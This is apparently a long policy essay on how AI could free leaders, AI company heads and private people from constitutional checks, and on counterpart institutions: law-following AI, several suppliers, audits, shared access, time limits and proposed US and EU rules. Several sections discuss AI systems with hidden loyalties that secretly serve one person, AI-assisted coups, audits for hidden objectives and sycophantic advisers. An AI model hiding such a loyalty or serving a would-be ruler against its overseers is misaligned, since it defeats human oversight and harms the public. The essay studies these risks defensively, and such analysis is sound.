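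In 2020 Meta created an Oversight Board of outside experts, including lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister, to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, so the company cannot simply stop paying when it loses a case. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. By the end of 2021 the board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overturning Meta's decision in 14.

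Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. It cannot dismiss an executive, block a product or stop Meta from training an AI model, and its policy recommendations are only advisory. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, and three months later the board complained that the company had acted hastily. In Madison's terms, the board's members may have enough motive to resist Meta, since their reputations depend on their independence, but Meta has given them the means to do so only on matters that hardly threaten Zuckerberg's control.

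### Amodei's delay

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he announced Anthropic's own measures. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

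Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety projects. Amodei rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

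Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much these steps would slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic maintained it while AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during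 each wait because the previous model is only slightly worse.

These forecasts depend on a speculative model of how AI will progress. They also measure only lost time, whereas six weeks of security work could be useful even if it did not delay anything dangerous. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

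The company that promised the delay can end it, so the delay is not a check, whatever its effect. As Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan*, "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." If Amodei decided in December that a rival was getting too far ahead, he could restart training without persuading anyone who had a reason to refuse. The trust could object by replacing directors, but it could have done that without the promise. Investors could sue Anthropic for lying to them about the delay, but not just for openly ending it. The company has changed its mind before. In 2023 it committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it adopted a new policy that no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did.

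The delay would become a check if someone else had to agree before training resumed. That person would need access to the company's evidence, a job the company could not take away, and a reason to care more about the danger than about the launch date.

### Why a promise may still be worth having

Amodei reasonably answers the complaint that his company gave up too little by saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone for a long time may lose its place to a less careful rival. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

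In the meantime, voluntary structures can do some good. A trust that can dismiss directors gives a worried employee somewhere to take evidence, and a public promise lets customers and journalists notice when the company breaks it. Designers of later institutions can also learn from early failures. OpenAI's board showed in five days that legal control means little if everyone can leave, a weakness that was not apparent from its documents. Anthropic called its trust an experiment in 2023 and said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

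Legislators can also turn companies' voluntary checks into law, much as Congress proposed making the two-term custom for presidents a constitutional rule. Amodei now wants laws requiring outside tests, evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models can help build their successors. He would also let the government block training or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Such a law would bind Anthropic's rivals too, so Anthropic would lose less by obeying it than by restraining itself alone, and an official rather than the company would decide when the restraint ended. Lifland expects serious problems with giving the government power to block training or release, but he supports it because he does not trust companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

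A company's promises may persuade legislators that they need not act, or the company may help write a law that only requires what it already does. California has partly turned such promises into obligations. Since January 2026, its law has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the state can enforce only the current version.

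## How AI could free a person from existing checks

Leaders have needed soldiers, officials and employees, so they have tolerated the risk that these people might refuse an order. AI may reduce that need by creating AI-augmented individuals, people who can each do the work of many because AI systems carry out their instructions. How far AI could free such a person depends on which checks already applied to them.

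| Person | Main checks today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| An officeholder with AI staff, such as a president | Courts, the legislature, elections, term limits, officials who may refuse | AI could do the officials' work |
| The head of an AI company | Directors, regulators, employees who may quit | AI could do the employees' work, and the company may keep its best systems to itself |
| A private person with neither office nor company | Ordinary law, the cost of hiring help, the AI supplier's terms of use | AI could make large projects cheap, with no hired helpers |

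A president has the most checks to escape, and a private person has the fewest because most constitutional duties don't bind private parties. But a private person also starts with little power. The head of an AI company has few constitutional duties and the earliest access to the most capable systems.

Augmentation can also mean changing the mind itself, through brain implants, drugs or genetic selection. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this as a possible way to get a very capable mind with acceptable motives. One would start with a decent person and raise that person's intelligence, whereas the makers of an autonomous AI must build its motives from scratch. He warns that the process could corrupt the person's motives. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cleverer people would be more dangerous unless they also became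 more moral, because one malicious person with enough knowledge can do enormous harm.

Bostrom's argument gives some reason to expect fewer bizarre goals from an enhanced human than from an autonomous AI, but no reason to expect less ambition or greed, which constitutions premised on distrust are meant to guard against. Most brain implants in use today treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and those that let paralysed people type or speak are still experimental, so AI staff are a nearer prospect than enhanced humans.

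### What AI agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. In January 2026, the best model it had tested succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its successor's figure was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

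These figures mostly describe work that a computer can check, such as code. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated the newest models borderline on this task, up from clearly below standard a year earlier.

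The gap between AI performance on tests and on ordinary work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate based on test scores with OpenAI's record of how its agents do on real tasks inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the test-based estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam discusses three objections: the index of test scores behind the estimate may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic's models may be well ahead of OpenAI's, and some of the real tasks may be impossible.

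How much AI's unreliability protects people from a ruler depends on the task. A ruler may not mind if a system for finding disloyal officials wrongly flags many loyal ones, but running an air force without officers would require a system that makes far fewer mistakes.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways advanced AI could help a small group take over a state. The first is an AI workforce that its builders have trained to obey one leader.

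They don't expect this to happen automatically. Lawmakers and the public would press for government systems that follow the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to give orders, and designers would have to decide what a system should do when the president calls an order lawful and a court has not yet ruled. In a war or other emergency, the designers might have little time to decide.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the reasons a human official in the United States has to resist an unlawful order. The law protects employees who refuse, a later president may prosecute those who obey, and many officials have moral commitments. An AI system has none of these reasons unless someone builds them in. It also cannot be imprisoned if the president fails, a risk that a South Korean officer had to consider in December 2024.

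Officials decide individually whether to carry out an order, and each decision can influence the next. If copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will tend to make the same decision, so a leader may face a complete refusal or none at all. Whoever trains the model therefore matters more than any single official used to.

Governments have taken early steps in this direction. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a US military system that analyses video, can do work that once took 2,000. In early 2025, the Trump administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government. These systems help officials rather than replace them. Armies still need soldiers, and most other coercion still needs people to carry it out physically. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid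 robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

### Hidden loyalties and fewer leaks

The second danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe is an AI system that appears to serve an institution but secretly serves one person. They think that person would most likely be the head of a leading AI company. They judged that researchers in 2025 could train a system to deceive its users, but that the deception was crude and easy to find. They also judged that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would have been very difficult. Hiding one would be easier if AI did most of the company's research, because fewer people would be watching.

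A hidden loyalty in an AI model would be especially damaging to the separation of powers. If the president's staff, congressional committees and the courts all took advice from the same compromised model, whoever it served could influence all three branches without their consent. Officials would still have the motives for resistance that Madison relied on, but they might not know that there was anything to resist.

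Even if government AI systems have no hidden loyalties, the public might learn less about what its government does. O'Keefe and colleagues note that insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. They expect these AI systems to keep secrets by default, which would give officials a reason to use them for the most controversial work. Suppose 100 people know about an illegal programme and each has a 3% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one talks. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance falls to 26%.

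O'Keefe and colleagues add that officials might use AI to act online without revealing that the government was responsible. A citizen who cannot tell who caused an injury has nobody to sue, and voters don't know whom to punish. O'Keefe and colleagues are concerned about future practice and give no case in which this has happened.

### Five routes to a stronger presidency

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks the main limits on American presidents have been practical ones like this, and that AI could remove them in five ways.

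| Route | What has limited presidents | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and came to an end | Constant AI-assisted attacks could justify a permanent emergency |
| Enforcement | Officials were too few to pursue every offence | The government could detect nearly every offence, including those Congress expected it to overlook |
| Public information | Persuading people took staff, time and money | Cheap personal messages could drown out opponents |
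| National security | Congress could investigate and demand briefings | Systems could be secret, hard to explain and finished before anyone reviews them |
| Control of the executive branch | No president could supervise nearly three million employees | A model trained on the president's views could screen their work |

The first four routes expand what a president can do, and the fifth gives the president more control over how officials do it. Rozenshtein says that none of the five requires AI more capable than people, and that existing law mostly permits them. His claims are therefore much less speculative than Forethought's, which depend on AI far more capable than that of 2025.

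Some of the existing checks are stronger than he suggests. He says courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies and cites Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency powers, but the Supreme Court ruled against those tariffs four months after his lecture. Enforcement also requires more than detection. An algorithm might identify every person in the country who has overstayed a visa, but officers would still have to find them, and many would be entitled to a hearing.

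AI could most plausibly free a president from existing checks by tightening control of the executive branch, because this requires neither an emergency nor new powers. Civil servants can now delay an order by misreading it or waiting for clearer instructions. A system that compared every memo with the president's speeches could expose these delays. It could also guess what the president would want on matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits. The guesses might be poor, because current models have weak judgement, but officials who wanted to keep their jobs might follow them anyway.

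DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks AI would give a president more power by sending information up to the president than by sending the president's preferences down to agencies. He proposes a single model that would advise the president, drawing on agents that each handle one department or task. Many restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency rules, which a president need not obey. But the Constitution would still limit surveillance of Americans, presidential records law would apply to some of the model's output, and only the president could make certain decisions, such as whether to sign a bill.

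DiNapoli also asks whether AI agents that replaced cabinet members would legally count as officers. If not, a president could rely on them without Senate confirmation. Presidents already have White House advisers who need no confirmation, but they can argue, resign and testify. A model that has learned to please its user might only agree, which DiNapoli names as a risk.

### Courts, Congress and elections

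A court can stop an unlawful act only if somebody sues before it is complete. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could let the government act so quickly and in so many places that judges could only award compensation afterwards, which is hard to win from the federal government and may not repair the harm. In the earlier example of the detention camps, the farmer had months to ask for an order halting construction. If an AI system froze every protester's bank account within an hour, a judge might not unfreeze them until a week later, after the protest was over.

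This problem is worse for Congress, which acts more slowly than a court and needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Its control of funding gives it some protection, because the president has to pay for computers as well as staff. That protection weakens if AI makes government cheaper or lets a president achieve the same result with fewer staff.

AI weakens term limits less than it weakens other checks. To stay in office past the end of a term, a president needs the help of legislators, judges, voters or a successor, who hold legal powers that no AI system has. But term limits also depend on people obeying the new president instead of the old one. In South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol's guards turned away investigators who came to arrest him, then stood aside twelve days later. AI guards designed to be loyal to him might have kept blocking the arrest.

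AI's deepest effect on elections could come without anyone abusing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' labour and taxes. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century. If AI did most of the work and the companies that own it paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens and lose little, much as rulers with oil revenue can. People would still vote, but they could no longer back up their votes by striking. The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, which it is still far from doing.

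### People who hold no office

Of these devices, only ordinary courts apply to the head of an AI company. The third danger Davidson and his co-authors describe is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them, and they may never sell the most dangerous ones. The number of leading companies could also shrink as training becomes more expensive. Within a company, the chief executive may be able to demand access that other employees don't have.

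Employees remain the main check inside such a company because it cannot yet continue without them, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set priorities and decide what to release. Losing 700 researchers today would still put a chief executive in serious trouble, but it would matter much less if AI could also choose the research.

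Outsiders may struggle to tell how close a company is to that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually deep access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase.

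A company could also become so rich that governments depended on it more than it depended on governments. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considers several versions of this scenario and calls them all quite speculative. No company currently earns as much as 1% of world output.

A private person has to rent AI from a company or run a freely available model. AI mainly lets that person act on a larger scale. Someone who wanted to spend an hour a day investigating each of 10,000 local council members would need 1,250 full-time employees, any of whom might object or call a reporter. With AI agents, that person would need only money for computing. The supplier might notice and close the account, and the council members could use similar agents to respond. For now, these two checks probably restrain private users more than any constitutional rule does.

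### Reasons to doubt that AI will concentrate power

Governments adopt technology slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues, who are worried about the problem, concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch and that government will probably stay behind private companies for some time. Armies have good reason to distrust a weapon that might misread an order. Similarly, 80,000 Hours points out that would-be rulers may hesitate to stake their lives on an AI system if they are not sure it will do what they want. They would still depend on agents they could not fully trust, even though those agents were no longer human.

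AI may also turn out less powerful than the forecasts assume. If agents still need close supervision on real work, a ruler who uses AI will need many supervisors, who can refuse. Progress in AI research might slow down instead of accelerating itself, which could let competitors catch up with the leader. Naam's figures support this view better than METR's do. But a forecast based on what agents could not do in early 2026 would already be wrong about software, so their present limits are weak protection for a constitution meant to last decades.

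AI systems also depend on physical things that other people control. They run in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and advanced chips. Most of those chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which uses machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. A chief executive can't order either company to keep delivering, and a government can cut off a data centre's power. This dependence restrains private people and companies much more than it does the state where the data centres are. O'Keefe and colleagues think it could even favour the executive, because a few buildings are easier to control than millions of skilled workers.

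Competition is a stronger reason for doubt. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, an official or a court can check one supplier's advice against another's, and a customer refused by one company can go to another. Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread AI even more widely. But a supplier cannot withdraw an open model from a government that abuses it. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped the Trump administration from using its model on employees' emails, because the model was open.

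Courts, legislators and citizens can use AI too. It could help a small congressional office read a budget or help a tenant prepare a lawsuit, so the weaker branches might gain as much as the president. O'Keefe and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that the gains would be equal. The president runs more programmes that could use AI and can decide alone to adopt it, while the 535 members of Congress have to agree on what they want from it.

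Finally, people who already have power will fight to keep it. 80,000 Hours counts the electorate, civil society and the media among them, and thinks existing institutions may prove strong enough, as long as they can tell what is going on.

### When augmented people would check one another

The most optimistic reply is that AI will make individuals much more powerful, but they would still restrain one another. Hume's argument that knaves can check other knaves doesn't require them to be weak. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, but doubts that everyone will.

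The first requirement of this view is therefore rough parity. If one person has four times as much power as each of the others, five opponents can still stop that person by cooperating. If the lead grows to twelve times, a coalition of ten fails even when nobody defects. A fixed lead in time can also become a larger lead in ability. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a company three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's. If progress became twice as fast, the same three months would mean tasks 3.2 times as long, though task length is only a crude proxy for power.

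The other requirement is the ability to act together. In Weingast's game, two groups that could have stopped the ruler gave in because neither expected the other to resist. Better AI would not have changed that expectation by itself. It might help opponents find one another and settle terms quickly, as private messages helped Cason and Mui's students. It might also hurt, through problems that 80,000 Hours lists: secrecy about what companies can do, change too fast for people to follow, advisers biased towards the companies that built them, and deliberate manipulation.

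The ruler in Weingast's game also kept power by sharing the proceeds with one of the groups. An AI company could similarly give its best systems to only some customers. Customers who would lose those systems by joining the opposition have a reason to stay out of it, even if together they could win.

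## Institutions that could check AI-augmented power

Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed counterparts to most of the old constitutional devices. Madison's test of means and motives applies to each proposal.

| Old device | Proposed counterpart | Who would enforce it | How a ruler could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates who refuse | AI systems that refuse unlawful or illegitimate orders | Developers, and whoever tests the systems | Change the rules, or buy a system without them |
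| Separation of powers | Several suppliers; AI tools for legislatures and courts | Purchasing officials; the legislature, through its budget | Favour one supplier; leave the other branches with worse tools |
| Audit on leaving office | Outside inspection of models for hidden loyalties | Independent auditors | Restrict what auditors see |
| Mixed constitution | Access to advanced AI for many parties | Regulators and competing developers | Cite the risk of misuse to keep access for a few |
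| Rotation in office | Time limits on control of powerful systems | Whoever has to renew the authority | Declare an emergency and extend it |

### Systems that refuse orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes positions, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders. It calls an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman". The proposal follows the ordinary law of agency, under which employees need not obey unlawful instructions and are liable for wrongs they commit on their employers' orders.

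Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight never recovers. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, there may be nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune. Because lawsuits would protect people poorly in such cases, O'Keefe and colleagues want a legal requirement that AI agents be tested for whether they obey the law before the government uses them in such roles. They also suggest letting courts cancel directives that an AI henchman issued.

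Proponents of law-following AI prefer that AI follow the law rather than values chosen by developers, because developers are a small and unrepresentative group, whereas elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them. But a law-following agent could still do a lot of damage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, an agent could lawfully investigate every local council member in the country.

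Rulers can also change the law or replace the judges. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's allies replaced the constitutional judges, and the new judges allowed him to run again. An AI system that obeyed the courts would have helped him do so.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In judging legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. But in a disputed election each side will accuse the other of a power grab, and a private company's model would have to judge which is right. Anthropic can also rewrite the document, and it does not cover some of the models the company trains for specialised uses.

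OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Human agency is one of the document's five values, but the document's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. How much the Model Spec restrains a powerful user therefore depends on where OpenAI draws those boundaries.

Forethought also suggests writing limits into government contracts, since a government cannot change a contract's terms by itself. But the government can still pressure a supplier that refuses its demands, and may take its business to a more willing one. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic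 challenged in court.

A legislature is better placed than a company to write the basic rules for AI systems that the government uses, because voters can remove legislators and the government cannot pressure a legislature by threatening to switch suppliers. Someone still has to interpret the rules quickly. If the system relies on the executive's own lawyers, a president needs only a favourable opinion from them to get around the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether this calls for reform of the Office of Legal Counsel, the justice department office that issues such opinions, in their 2026 agenda on AI in the executive branch.

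*AI 2027*, a scenario that *Law-Following AI* quotes, suggests that military AI could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This would resemble the hesitation of South Korean troops in December 2024. It would protect a country much less if the military had hardly any human soldiers left.

### Several suppliers and better-equipped branches

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI cannot affect every weapon. The suppliers also need to use different underlying models. Suppose an agency carries out an order only if systems from two suppliers both accept it, and each system would wrongly accept a certain illegal order one time in ten. If they fail independently, both will accept it one time in a hundred. If both are built on the same model, they will tend to fail together, and the second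 system adds little protection. The second system also creates delay. If each system wrongly refuses 2% of lawful orders, the two together could block nearly 4%.

Purchasing officials have little reason to add a second supplier, since one system is cheaper to buy and easier to run. A legislature would probably have to require one and pay for it.

Forethought also wants to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, or using a large group could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. As a last resort, officials could use remote off switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. Anyone who held all the switches could disarm the country, so several people would need to share control of them.

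In their agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how the other branches could keep up with an executive that uses AI. They ask, for example, whether designers could make executive AI comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas, send committees live updates, or report wrongdoing to Congress. They also ask whether AI could help Congress draft laws quickly and help judges match the executive's expertise.

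These tools would make Congress better able to resist a president, but not more willing to do so. A majority loyal to the president could ignore the live updates. Forethought's advice to share information with legislators from every major party is important because the opposition has a reason to read that information.

### Inspecting models for hidden loyalties

Athenian auditors examined each official's accounts when the official left office. An AI system may stay in use indefinitely, so auditors would have to inspect it before anyone uses it and again whenever it changes. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. The results are encouraging for audits that include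 access to both, but a company with a real secret would probably hide it more carefully.

Forethought proposes giving auditors the model, its data, the training code, and a record of changes to that code. Companies could also divide the work of building a model among separate teams, so that nobody could insert a loyalty alone. After training, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in several safe places. Any later change to the model would change its fingerprint, but a matching fingerprint cannot show that the original model had no inserted loyalty.

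Auditors have a reason to please the company that chooses and pays them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This creates more auditors, but they would be more independent if someone other than the developers hired them.

A company far ahead of its rivals might also defeat an honest auditor. Its AI researchers could put more work into hiding a loyalty than the auditor could into finding it. Auditors could use a rival company's models, but only if those models were nearly as good. Effective inspection therefore depends partly on competition between developers.

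### Sharing access without arming everyone

Wide access to advanced AI would prevent one person from monopolising it, much as a mixed constitution divides power, but it could also give terrorists a way to make weapons. Forethought deals with this by treating each kind of capability differently:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, which should not spread widely.
- People who protect critical computer systems should get hacking capabilities first, so that they can fix weaknesses before others exploit them.
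- Employees and auditors should share the best capabilities for AI research, so that nobody can create a loyalty that others cannot detect.
- The public should usually have access to planning and strategy capabilities.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a dangerous capability to kill many people. If a million people had access, about 100 of them would do so. If only 20 had access, there would be about a 0.2% chance that the group included such a person, and no single holder would have a monopoly. A small group can therefore avoid most of the danger of both mass killing and monopoly, provided its members are independent, since 20 officials whom the same president can dismiss are little safer than one.

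The leading developer has a commercial reason to sell access, but it may gain more by keeping its best system to itself. It can also justify secrecy by citing the risk of misuse. When a company withholds a capability from the public, a regulator should therefore ask who can still use it. If only the chief executive and a few colleagues can, the restriction reduces the risk of terrorism but increases the risk of a coup.

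*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is closer to the classical mixed constitution. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that all four check one another. But the Roman people and Senate had their own interests to defend, while an AI system whose rules come from its owner would mostly give that owner a second share of power.

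### Time limits on control

None of these proposals contains a real counterpart to rotation in office, so what follows is conjecture. A legislature could make an official's authority over a powerful AI system lapse after 90 days unless a body outside the official's control renewed it. If the authority lapsed, the official's passwords would stop working. As with a term limit, the official would need other people's help to stay in control.

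An official who controlled the engineers could have them issue new passwords. In a war, the renewing body might also approve every request, much as the Roman Senate repeatedly extended its generals' commands. The rule would work best if the engineers answered to the renewing body and faced prosecution for helping anyone keep access after the deadline.

Models would need to rotate too. A system trained on one president's views might remain under the next, as J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI. Forethought warns that models could pass hidden loyalties on to their successors, so replacing a model would help only if it had no part in building the new one.

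### American bills and European rules

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on advanced AI by early December 2026, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The EU's AI Act is already in force.

| Measure | Who tests models | Who can block one | Whom the blocker answers to |
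|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government, through the new regulatory system | The president |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval before release | The president |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary | The president |
| EU AI Act | Developers; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Commission | The European Parliament and EU courts |

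The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the American bills, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could still act if a president told the federal regulator not to.

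The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, in effect writing the Trump administration's current approach into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which matters because a chief executive could misuse a system the company never sells. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

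All three bills share a weakness as checks on a president, because the regulator would sit in a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. A president who benefited from a dangerous system could tell the secretary not to regulate it. Moving the regulator to an independent agency might not help much, since the Supreme Court has let the president keep members of such agencies out of office while they challenge their dismissal.

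A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. This raises a similar problem, because the department also answers to the president.

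The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is further from the people it might need to restrain. Since August 2026 it has been able to tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine the developer if it refuses. The Commission has no army, the European Parliament can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. But the Act exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a coup would be most dangerous. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that the Act's risk categories focus on particular uses and pay too little attention to who controls the underlying technology.

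### Whether oversight makes the state too strong

A government that can inspect and block every advanced model may gain the power that these checks are meant to limit. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, warns that governments have often cited threats to justify taking away people's freedom, sometimes real ones, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy period. Barak works on AI safety and supports safeguards, but argues that no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence", whether a government, a careful company or a well-behaved AI.

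The objection is serious. Under the American bills, for example, a commerce secretary could delay the models of a company that had refused a surveillance contract with the president and approve those of a more cooperative rival.

A power to stop a model is much less dangerous than a power to use it if the regulator treats every company alike, but a regulator that blocks selectively could help a favoured company gain a monopoly. Courts could limit such favouritism if the regulator had to give reasons for each decision and companies could appeal quickly. Separating the testers from the official who can block a model would also help, because that official would find it harder to invent a danger. The SAFE AI Act gives up some of that separation in return for evaluators who don't depend on companies for their pay.

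A better reply is to restrict the government's own AI first. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that requiring approval for private AI agents could seriously restrict liberty, and they are most enthusiastic about testing agents for government roles. Such tests restrict officials without giving them any new power over citizens. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills mainly regulate AI developers. Passing one without also restricting the government's own use of AI could leave a future president with more control over AI companies and few new limits on AI in the executive branch.

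### One system, from purchase to a contested order

Suppose the US Treasury wants an AI system that can freeze bank accounts within minutes to stop money laundering. Congress can refuse to pay for it, or attach conditions. It could require two suppliers with different underlying models, and require both models to accept an order before the system acts. It could also prohibit banks from freezing an account unless a court has electronically signed the order, and let customers sue a bank that freezes their account without that signature.

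The Treasury cannot use the system without a certificate from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The office hires inspectors to check both models for hidden loyalties and test whether they refuse illegal orders, and it keeps copies of the models' fingerprints. The president nominates the head of the office for a 15-year term but cannot unilaterally dismiss them, so the head has less to fear from refusing a certificate than a Treasury official would.

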